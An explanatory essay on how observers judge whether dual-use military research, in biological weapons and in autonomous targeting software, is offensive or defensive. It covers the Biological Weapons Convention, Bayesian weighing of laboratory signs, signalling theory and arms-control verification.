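# Judging Military Intent from Dual-Use Research: Biological Weapons and Autonomous Targeting

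## Why is it hard to tell what a military laboratory intends?

Dual-use research can serve both a permitted or civilian purpose and a prohibited or military one. This makes it hard for observers outside a programme to judge its purpose, whether they are foreign governments and their intelligence services, inspectors or independent researchers. Governments have struggled with this problem longest over biological weapons, which a treaty has banned since 1975, while medical and defensive work on the same diseases remains lawful. The problem is newer for autonomous targeting, which is software that finds, identifies, tracks or selects targets for weapons and may also decide to attack.

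A team building a detector for germs needs to release a harmless stand-in inside a sealed chamber and measure how the cloud behaves, but the same measurements could also help someone planning an attack. According to the US National Academies, developers test detectors in chambers and aerosol wind tunnels, often with stand-ins instead of live agents, to learn how fast a device responds and how often it raises a false alarm. In 1993 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service and the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center each listed signs of a biological weapons programme, and both lists include equipment for aerosol tests. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a study from about 2004 by a former researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reproduces both lists. A strict reading of either one would put the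 detector team under suspicion.

Software raises the same difficulty. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures, or the objects in them, into categories. If engineers train one to spot vehicles in drone video, a rescue service can use it to find cars stranded by a flood, and an army can use it to find vehicles to strike. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology with military uses ranging from logistics to target identification. One of her examples is a combat drone whose classifier mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and reports them to its remote command. A rescue crew would lose a few minutes over the same mistake. The difference lies in how people use the classifier's output, which an observer could not learn by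 studying the program.

### Three meanings of "intent"

People who argue about a laboratory's intent often mean different things by it. They may mean the purpose of a single project, including why the scientists ran an experiment and what their sponsor wanted from it. They may mean the state's settled policy on whether to have the weapon. Or they may mean a choice that nobody has made yet, which may fall to future leaders.

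A military laboratory's intentions are hard to tell from its research because similar work can serve offensive or defensive policies. When the United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969, the presidential directive confined the country to defensive research and development but did not preclude "research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. An American scientist could therefore spend years studying how a biological attack works under a policy that forbade one. The Soviet Union ran an enormous offensive programme, yet a former SIPRI researcher found some of the same laboratory techniques in the later defensive programmes of Russia, Britain and the United States, and in civilian medical research.

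That researcher had first tried to separate offensive from defensive biological research in 1970, in a background paper for a microbiology congress. The paper concluded that this was perhaps possible, but that the verdict depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national programme around the project. The researcher later conceded that this reasoning was circular, which "significantly undercut its value". If an observer interprets the project in light of the programme, and then uses the project as evidence about the programme, the original suspicion looks like a finding. Independent information about the programme, such as from a defector or a captured document, would avoid this circularity, provided it is true.

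Other claims concern what a state might do later. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes General Pan and colleagues, Chinese military writers who held that the United States had kept "a latent capability in biological warfare" after 1969 through defensive research at the Army's infectious disease institute. This claim proves very little about American policy. It is probably right about what a future American government could do, but the same is true of any state with a good defence laboratory. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, reasoned similarly about Cuba in 2002, explaining that Washington had not said Cuba had biological weapons, only that it had the "capacity and capability to conduct such research". The former SIPRI researcher replied that such a standard would very likely have to cover every country in Europe, an objection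 that applies equally to the Chinese claim.

Capability matters to a government that has to plan for the worst, but it is poor evidence of a decision. States use confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or access, to reduce suspicion, and Puscas lists a change of course after a change in domestic politics among the common ways these measures fail. Even a treaty commitment is open to revision. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, but a party may withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, as the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov explains in an *Introductory Note* (2021) on the treaty for the United Nations. It must then explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council.

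### Doctrine and laboratory evidence

Observers judge intent partly from doctrine, which is what a state says it will and will not do in published policy, military manuals and treaty talks. In a typical statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has always stood for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of all weapons of mass destruction. Such statements are easy to make, and a state bent on cheating would make them too. Doctrine is still worth reading closely because two versions of the same policy may differ. In January 2002, the US Department of Defense told the public that the government had ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969, but the directive issued that month had left room for research into offensive aspects. An observer who knew only the public statement would take any American study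 of an attacker's methods as proof of bad faith, even though the directive gave reason to expect such studies.

Scientific papers from a military laboratory give methods and results, but usually not why a ministry paid for the work. Patents are a weaker guide because inventors often claim uses they never pursue. Test records are more useful because they show which conditions someone thought important, and purchases and buildings indicate scale. This laboratory evidence bears most directly on individual projects, so observers have to infer how it relates to the policy set out in doctrine. Much of the difficulty in judging a state's intent comes from that inference.

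The stage of the work also matters. Research finds out how something behaves, development turns the finding into a design and tests prototypes, and production makes the result in quantity. In the detector example, measuring the cloud is research, building a trial sensor is development, and making enough sensors to equip an army is production. An attacker's programme would pass through the same stages but end with a weapon.

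The steps are hard to separate, however. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, governments have never agreed on definitions that precisely distinguish research from development. Evidence of development does not settle intent either, because the United States considers it permissible to build an individual munition for defensive testing, so a prototype weapon may belong to a defensive programme. Small stocks may also be defensive, because designers of protective equipment may need something to test it against. The former SIPRI researcher, discussing the US government's practice of accusing other states, asked how much testing is too much and how large a stock is too large, and noted that nobody had ever answered.

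An American analysis that fed into the 1969 decision offered a partial answer. Its drafters accepted that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research and development, so they distinguished programmes by emphasis. A defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would concentrate on mass production, turning agents into weapons and standardising the results. This distinction is sensible, but the clearest differences appear late, and an observer who waits for them may be certain only when a state is close to having an arsenal.

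Large-scale production can reveal intent late in a weapons program, but it is a fainter signal for software. Once engineers have trained a classifier, they can copy it onto a thousand drones at almost no cost, so only the drones themselves need factories.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and has been in force since 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 member states. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

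Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each member undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of items. Paragraph 1 covers biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, if their types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventing disease). Paragraph 2 covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

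Under Paragraph 1, whether an agent is lawful depends on its type, quantity and purpose, not on a list of forbidden germs. The same agent may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant, and a quantity that suits one may be impossible to explain in the other. Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" test, but the more common name, also used in PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, is the general purpose criterion. Its great advantage is that it does not go out of date. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) point out that it already covers pathogens designed with artificial intelligence, because it depends on purpose rather than technology. However, purpose is the hardest thing for an outsider to prove, and they regard this difficulty and the resulting lack of verification as the treaty's critical weakness.

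Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have obliged members not to conduct or permit research "aimed at production" of the forbidden items, and an earlier British working paper had proposed opening such research to international investigation if necessary. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. The British wording might not have made observers' work much easier, since they would still have had to judge what the research was aimed at. The right to investigate would have helped them more.

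Much doubt remains about threat assessment, which is defensive research that studies or reproduces an attacker's methods in order to prepare against them. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes the area between forbidden offensive work and permitted defensive work as "gray" and "wide", and lawyers still dispute how Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies inside it. Negotiators in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which tried to write a verification protocol until the talks collapsed in 2001, could not agree on whether to clarify the article's terms. Some delegations thought definitions were indispensable to any verification, while others objected that defining the terms would in effect amend the treaty.

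The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. An international organisation implements the chemical weapons treaty, whereas the Convention has a support unit in Geneva with four staff posts, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's 2025 background document. The unit's work is largely administrative. It services meetings, collects members' annual reports and helps with national implementation. States are still negotiating over compliance and verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported in September that the working group on the subject had five negotiating days left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027.

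Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of violating the treaty can call for consultations, either directly with that state or among all the members. Article VI lets it submit a complaint, with its evidence, to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. Russia used both routes in 2022 over US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, as Zanders (2023) recounts in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*.

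### The stages of autonomous targeting

Software can take over a strike in stages. It can find an object in the sensor data, such as a warm shape on a road, identify it as a truck, a bus or an armoured vehicle, and track it as it moves among other traffic or passes behind trees. It can then select that vehicle, out of everything it is tracking, as something to attack. The decision to attack comes next. Some systems have a human approval step, where a person must authorise the attack before the system carries it out. Without one, the software can run from sensor to strike by itself.

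The flood-rescue classifier does the finding and identifying, and could do the tracking with a little more code. The army's version need not differ much for these steps, except perhaps in its labels, since a rescue crew has little use for a category of armoured vehicles. The two uses start to differ when the military system selects a target. The human approval step is even harder to see from the laboratory, because it may be only a setting in the larger system, and the classifier works the same way whether or not the setting is on. In Puscas's example of the buses, the drone reports to a remote command, where someone may notice the error. If the designers removed that person, the classifier would make the same error and the passengers would lose that protection.

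No treaty specifically bans autonomous targeting. The latest UN-backed talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a plan to work on a possible accord until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The general law of war does apply, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a weapon review, a state's legal examination of a new weapon. But autonomous targeting has no equivalent of the general purpose criterion, so an observer has no forbidden purpose to look for in a targeting laboratory. The observer can ask whether the work fits the state's own doctrine, such as a promise to keep a human approval step. However, the state's leaders have probably not decided whether they would keep that promise while losing a war.

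## How much can a laboratory finding reveal about intent?

A laboratory finding is evidence of an offensive programme only if it turns up more often in offensive programmes than in defensive ones. An observer who knows that an attacker would need a test chamber can easily grow more suspicious on learning that a laboratory has one, without asking how many defenders have one too. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires considering both kinds of programme. The ratio is the probability of the finding if the programme is offensive, divided by its probability if the programme is defensive.

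### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks, before seeing any laboratory evidence, that a military biology programme has a 20% chance of being offensive. This estimate is called the prior. The observer then learns that the programme has a sealed chamber for aerosol tests, which they would expect in 90% of offensive programmes and 60% of defensive ones.

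Of 1,000 programmes like this one, 200 would be offensive and 800 defensive. The chamber would be found in 180 of the offensive programmes and 480 of the defensive ones, so 180 of the 660 programmes with a chamber would be offensive. Finding a chamber therefore raises the estimated probability that a programme is offensive from 20% to about 27%, which is not much for something that appears on official lists of warning signs.

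Suppose instead the observer learns that the programme has ordered more filled munitions than testing could use up. Perhaps 30% of offensive programmes would show this, since many would hide the order or not have got that far, compared with 0.5% of defensive programmes. In the imaginary 1,000, that means 60 offensive programmes and 4 defensive ones, so the estimated chance that the programme is offensive rises to about 94%.

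The same sum is quicker in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The chamber has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90 divided by 60), which gives odds of 0.375, or a 27% probability that the programme is offensive. The munitions order has a ratio of 60, which gives odds of 15, or a 94% probability. Most offensive programmes in the example show no such order, but it is strong evidence when found because defensive programmes almost never show one.

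The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 0.5%. If the true figure were 5%, the estimate would be 60% instead of 94%. Nobody can measure the true figure, because that would take hundreds of well-understood defensive programmes and the world does not have that many. Observers can easily set it too low. Someone who forgot that a defender may build a munition for testing, for example, would put the chance of finding one in a defensive programme near zero.

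Informants and analysts can also be wrong, so even a finding that would be damning if true cannot be much stronger evidence than the reporting behind it allows. Suppose they mistakenly report a munitions order in 2% of the programmes that have none. About 16 defensive programmes with a false report would then join the 4 with a real order, and the estimate would fall from 94% to 76%.

Failing to find something is also evidence if the observer has searched properly. In the example, 10% of offensive programmes and 40% of defensive ones have no chamber, so a thorough search that finds none lowers the estimate from 20% to about 6%, a larger change than finding one produced. Finding no munitions order lowers the estimate only to 15%, because most offensive programmes would not show one. The same reasoning applies when a state leaves something out of a declaration.

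### Counting the same evidence twice

A laboratory with a test chamber for germ detectors will probably also have harmless stand-ins for the germs, air samplers, protective suits, vaccinated staff and army funding. If an observer lists ten such items, gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplies the ratios, the combined ratio is about 58. This raises the estimate from 20% to 94%, the same level it reached with the munitions order.

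Multiplying the ten likelihood ratios is a mistake, because multiplying is valid only if each item would still be informative to someone who already knew about the others. Here every item follows from having a defence programme. Once the observer knows about the chamber, air samplers are almost certain to be present whether the programme is offensive or defensive, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ten items should count as one, and the estimate should stay near 27%. For the same reason, three intelligence reports from one defector should count as one.

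Observers with different priors can disagree without either reasoning badly. If one starts at 5% and another at 90%, learning about the chamber should move them to about 7% and 93%. The error comes when the prior affects how an observer reads the evidence. An observer who starts at 90% and sees something equally common in both kinds of programme should stay at 90%, but the finding feels like confirmation because it fits what the observer already believes. Such an observer takes secrecy as concealment and also dismisses openness as a show for visitors.

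Those last two readings cannot both be right. The prior must equal the average of the estimates the observer would reach after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, the observer has a 66% chance of finding a chamber and moving to 27%, and a 34% chance of finding none and moving to 6%, which averages about 20%. So if secrecy raises an observer's suspicion, openness must lower it. An observer whose suspicion rises in either case is no longer using the evidence. In biological cases, this error is often circular reasoning between project and programme.

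### The security dilemma

Misreading a defensive programme can be dangerous because the other side may respond. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave an influential account of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in turn, and everyone may end up worse off, even if nobody wanted to attack.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also allow it to attack. When they don't, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to acquire offensive weapons first. Finding offensive weapons therefore has a high likelihood ratio for aggressive intent. States can also agree to ban the weapons that are mainly useful for attack.

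One of Jervis's examples concerns quantity, which is also part of the general purpose criterion. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. The question was a good one, but Jervis warned that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

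Delegates to the disarmament talks between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The French foreign minister held that the only way to tell them apart was by the intentions of the country concerned. On that view, the distinction can't be used as evidence of intent. His British counterpart, Sir John Simon, answered that some cases were clear even if no exact line could be drawn. Jervis largely agreed with Simon, but pointed out that aggressors want defences too. Hitler built forts, as France did. A state that planned to use a biological weapon would likewise want to protect its own soldiers, so protective work on its own is weak evidence of a programme's purpose.

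### Cheap statements and costly acts

A defensive state that wants to be believed has to say or do something that an offensive state would not copy. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) summarises the usual theory, which draws on work by James Fearon and Andrew Kydd. If a statement takes no sacrifice or risk to make, states with good and bad intentions can both make it, so it does not reveal which kind of state is speaking. Theorists call such statements cheap talk.

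Most doctrine reveals little about intent, because offensive states profess it almost as often as defensive ones. Suppose every defensive state says that it opposes biological weapons, and so do 98% of offensive ones. The statement then lowers an observer's estimate of the probability that a state is offensive from 20% to 19.7%. A refusal would be alarming, but almost no state refuses.

An act is more informative if it uses up resources the state cannot recover or makes a later change of course difficult. But it must also be much harder on an offensive state than on a defensive one. An offensive state can also afford a lavish conference on peaceful biology, so holding one leaves the likelihood ratio near 1. An offensive state has more to lose by letting foreign scientists choose, without notice, which rooms of a laboratory to enter. If 60% of defensive states would accept this and only 10%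 of offensive ones, acceptance would lower the estimated probability that a state is offensive from 20% to 4%. Dismantling a production plant in front of witnesses should work similarly, as long as the state has no second plant.

Yarhi-Milo lists joining binding international institutions and signing arms control agreements, especially agreements with effective verification, among the acts that theorists treat as costly signals. By that standard, joining the Biological Weapons Convention is a weak signal, because the treaty has no inspectors and a state that cheats, as the Soviet Union did, loses little by signing.

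### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The theory describes how a careful observer should judge intent, but Yarhi-Milo studied how real observers did it. She examined British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials. She compared three explanations, which were that observers follow an adversary's costly actions, that they follow its military strength, and that different observers pay attention to different things. The third explanation fitted the evidence best.

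Intelligence organisations mostly counted weapons. The British Chiefs of Staff judged Germany largely by the pace of its rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin used the same kind of evidence but correctly expected war in the autumn of 1939, when he thought the German army would be at its most efficient.

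American analysts also used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. Yarhi-Milo calls this logic tautological.

Political leaders relied more on what they learned from meeting foreign leaders. Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of the Soviet Union, although Gorbachev's major concessions mattered too. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled deferring to the president's reading of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev because Carter had met him and Turner had not. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

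Prior beliefs shaped how officials interpreted even acts that involved large sacrifices or risks. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still believed the Soviet Union was expansionist despite Gorbachev's concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed it was merely opportunistic rather than expansionist after it invaded Afghanistan. A strong prior can justify only a small change of view, but evidence with a likelihood ratio far from 1 should produce some change.

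Yarhi-Milo chose not to assess whether these observers were right. All of them worked for democracies that were judging dictatorships, and they were trying to predict territorial expansion, not the purpose of a laboratory. Still, her results should worry anyone who hopes to settle a dispute with technical evidence. She expected leaders to neglect dry material such as weapon counts and doctrinal manuals, however reliable, and the archives largely confirmed this. Leaders deciding what to do about a suspect laboratory may give its test records less weight than a personal conversation.

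### Transparency against security

If neither statements nor weapon counts can settle the matter, states can try allowing outside inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that an arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes other weaknesses. If catching cheating requires more access than a state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

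The width of that gap depends partly on the technology, according to the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They describe technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much outsiders need to see. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much sensitive information an inspection would expose.

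Distinguishability can be judged by four features: a technology's physical characteristics, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert civilian versions to military use. A warship differs from a cargo ship in its guns and armour, and most shipyards would need a long time to turn one into the other. Microscopic agents look the same whatever their purpose. Integration depends on a technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread.

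Drones show why integration matters. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones and let inspectors check civilian drone factories for secret production. The inspectors would also learn where and how the host could build every other kind of military drone, which would help an enemy choose targets in a war. They might also learn commercial secrets about power systems. Inspecting a nuclear power plant would reveal much less, because the plant has little connection with the rest of a country's armed forces.

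Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some of these technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes, which fall into four patterns.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with several workable ways to check them |
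| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical technology, rockets before 1970 | Intrusive inspections or a narrow ban, and sometimes no deal |
| High | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited inspections |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 | No agreement, except the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks verification |

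Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where checking compliance requires access so close that it reveals too much. They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, neutral in five and moderate in one, modern biotechnology.

Rockets are their most persuasive example because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had located the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. Washington asked for extensive inspections, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could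 now distinguish the two, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits.

By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on space. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that information disclosed through cooperative monitoring could create an unacceptable risk.

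### Applying the theory to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and states would not want to show rivals that code because their other weapons and industries would use similar software. They suggest that governments try to regulate how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, though violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

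This forecast goes further than their data. They left out technologies that can only be a component of a weapon or improve one, a category that includes an image classifier for a drone. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have scored as dead-zone cases, and that including them would have made the theory look stronger than it deserved. They think the benefits of restraint were small in those cases, so the lack of agreements to limit these technologies does not show that verification was the obstacle.

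In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), a researcher at OpenAI, applies distinguishability to foundation models, which are large AI models that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper rates each stage of development separately. Distinguishability is very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for the software built around a model, and high for the hardware that the system controls. Distinguishability also falls as models become more general, because a model that can do most office work can probably do many military tasks too. These ratings are Hickey's own judgements, and the paper does not test them against a set of cases.

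Fine-tuning gives an observer the most useful detail. In this later stage, which takes far fewer resources, engineers train a general model on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Hickey points out that this smaller set reveals more about the developer than the original training data does. A flood-rescue service would be unlikely to have thousands of labelled pictures of one army's armoured vehicles, so such pictures would have a high likelihood ratio for military use. They would be much weaker evidence about whether a human must approve an attack, since an army that requires approval needs the same pictures. Because fine-tuning takes few resources, a laboratory without such pictures today could have them next month.

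*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), which Hickey also co-authored, suggests a way to ease the conflict between transparency and security. States could share the results of tests on their models, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. Other governments would learn how the model behaves, with less risk of learning how it was built. This could help states avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack. It would do less to reveal intent, because test results describe the model and not what a state plans to do with it. Shoker and colleagues say that having a general-purpose model does not show how a state plans to use it either.

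### How much weight should technology carry?

Theories that explain arms control by the nature of weapons have long had critics. Hickey, citing a 1984 critique by Jack Levy, notes that offence-defence theory has been criticised for vague claims, variables that are hard to measure, and doubtful predictive power. Vaynman and Volpe address some of these criticisms by focusing on civilian and military uses, which are usually easier to separate than attack and defence, and by writing down rules for scoring each case. But they scored the cases for their own theory themselves.

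Some scholars offer a political explanation instead, blaming the failure of the anti-satellite talks on the collapse of US-Soviet relations at the end of 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, and that the two governments had signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June. This is a good reply for the first round of talks, but less so for the early 1980s, when relations were bad enough to explain failure even if technology had played no part. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, not that it decides the outcome.

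A more serious problem is their treatment of chemistry and biology. Their table gives the two the same scores for the period since 1953, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet it puts chemistry among the cases where inspection is possible and biology in the dead zone. They justify chemistry's placement by saying that chemical weapons had a niche military role, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. The two variables therefore cannot explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. The difference may come from the politics of the two negotiations or the amounts of material involved.

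The theory also addresses an easier problem than the one observers face in biology. It deals with distinguishing military from civilian uses, but the Biological Weapons Convention allows military work for protection, so an observer may know that a laboratory belongs to the army and still not know whether its work is lawful.

States can also partly choose how distinguishable their programs are. The Soviet Union presumably moved its missiles into silos to protect them, but the move also made them easier for American analysts to identify. A government could deliberately make its detector research easier for other states to interpret by housing it separately from threat assessment work and opening the detector building to visitors. However, a state that was cheating could do the same and keep its weapons work somewhere else.

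## What signs have observers used to tell offensive from defensive biological work?

Milton Leitenberg, the SIPRI researcher whose 1970 study ended in a circular argument, said his judgements had been guided by "the intent" of the national programme. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* he notes that the phrase became common, though it did not make the judgement any easier. In 1984 Tom Dashiell, a Pentagon official who worked on the American biodefence build-up, said a better definition of defensive research would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to write.

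A dispute over VECTOR, a Russian virology institute, shows how much an observer's knowledge of the programme can matter. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of part of the Soviet weapons programme, told the US Senate that VECTOR had engineered a virus as a step towards a weapon. VECTOR officials agreed that they had made the virus but said it was for a vaccine, and a US Army laboratory had done closely related vaccine work. Alibek's evidence came from outside the experiment. He said he had been in office when the programme devised it and that the vaccine was a cover story. If he was right, his testimony avoids the circularity. Leitenberg thought it reasonably certain that such a Soviet project had existed, but found that the two contradictory claims alone could not settle the matter.

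### The lists of 1993

For most countries, intelligence services have to make these judgements without an insider like Alibek, and in 1993 two services wrote down the signs they used. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service listed twelve in its first public report. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Former KGB Details Nuclear Arms Spread*, the report described 16 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America as having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or moving towards them.

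Some of the twelve signs concern people, such as training troops or sabotage groups to use biological weapons, or seeking out specialists in these weapons or in protection against them. Others concern buildings, equipment and supplies, including high-security laboratories, secret military biomedical sites, aerosol equipment, and vaccine stocks larger than a country needs in peacetime. An outbreak of a dangerous disease that is unusual for the region also counts. The threshold for fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow, is 50 litres for a single vessel, low enough to include those in a small brewery. The equivalent American threshold is 500 litres.

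Leitenberg remarked that the Russian list would always have fitted the Soviet Union's own programme. It covers everything a very large programme might contain, including an accidental outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979. A smaller programme might show few of the signs.

Besides the twelve signs, the Russian analysts describe political, economic, scientific and military ones, and insist that a judgement is valid only if it draws on all four groups (JPRS 1993, an English translation published by the US government's Joint Publications Research Service). The political signs include staying out of treaties, refusing inspections and failing to respond officially to an accusation. The indirect military signs include an intensive civil defence programme with matching medical research, which a state would also set up if it feared an attack. The analysts concluded that nothing could replace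 human intelligence for finding chemical and biological weapons, because the production sites are barely noticeable from outside.

The US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center's list, *Signatures for Biological Warfare Facilities*, instead compares a weapons facility with a "legitimate facility" on about forty features. These fall into five categories: funding and personnel; facilities, security and equipment; technical considerations; safety; and process flow, meaning how materials move through the plant. The weapons facility has military funding, guard towers, refrigerated bunkers and equipment for filling weapons. The legitimate one has private or non-military funding, badges at the door, cold rooms and equipment for filling bottles.

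Leitenberg thought the pairs were a reasonable way to tell a weapons plant from a pharmaceutical or other commercial site. But a defensive military laboratory, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits, would also match many entries in the weapons column. It has military funding and staff, guards, dangerous strains, exhaust filters and often an aerosol chamber. The list is therefore much more useful for distinguishing a military laboratory from a drug company than for showing whether the laboratory's work is offensive or defensive.

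Leitenberg also reproduces two later or undated American lists. One has no second column, and its personnel signs are just professions, such as microbiologist and veterinarian. He thought these signs had especially little value because thousands of universities, hospitals and companies employ such people.

### Which signs would a lawful laboratory also show?

A sign is useful only if offensive programmes show it much more often than lawful laboratories do. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report to the US Congress, *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, found no signature that unambiguously separates offensive from defensive work at the research and development stage, because both need the same knowledge and techniques. It found better prospects at the weaponisation stage, when a programme studies whether an agent would work in war and how forces would use it, because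 such work has no obvious civilian counterpart.

The table below sorts some of the listed signs on that basis. The frequencies are rough judgements, since nobody has counted.

| Sign | Civilian high-containment laboratory | Military biodefence programme |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous microbes not native to the area | Often | Often |
| Exhaust filters, decontamination showers, safety staff | Nearly always | Nearly always |
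| Guards, fences and security clearances | Often | Nearly always |
| Military money and staff | Seldom | Always |
| Aerosol test chamber | Sometimes | Often |
| Few or declining publications | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Vaccine stocks beyond ordinary civilian need | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Buildings for filling munitions | Never | Hardly ever |
| Troops trained to use biological weapons | Never | Hardly ever |

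The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would show the first three signs, as Leitenberg points out for foreign microbes and high security. Containment is also a poor sign because a weapons programme can operate without a high-security laboratory. In 1986 the analyst Raymond Zilinskas suggested that checking a country's highest-security laboratories was probably the best single way to establish that it had no weapons programme. Leitenberg replied that neither Iraq's weapons programme nor the offensive programmes of the Second World War had such a laboratory.

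Munitions filling is at the other extreme. A defender may build a single munition for testing, so one device is weaker evidence of offensive work than a building designed to fill munitions in quantity. Opinions on this have shifted. Forrest Frank's 1974 doctoral thesis on the American decision to give up biological weapons listed developing filled munitions and testing live agents in the open air among the activities that a defensive programme could not easily justify.

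Observers seldom see the strong signs. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the odds of finding a "smoking gun", such as a filled munition, to be quite low. Its analysts thought that several signs of production and weaponisation, combined with intelligence and a state's own declarations, might still add up to strong circumstantial evidence. Signs that come as a set, such as guards, filters and foreign microbes, would not add up in this way.

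The analysts also warned against "mirror-imaging", or judging other countries by American standards. Expensive safety equipment is ordinary in one country's plants and odd in another's, so observers should first learn what local commercial plants look like. This was easier in 1993, because relatively few civilian laboratories outside rich countries handled dangerous microbes. As more countries develop a biotechnology industry, equipment that once stood out there becomes normal.

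### When the papers stop

One of the American lists includes "Publications - None or Decrease" as a sign of offensive work. A state that starts weapons work may forbid its scientists to publish on the subject, so a steady series of papers stops. Western analysts reportedly used such gaps, along with the award of academic honours, to work out which fields of biology Soviet military scientists had entered.

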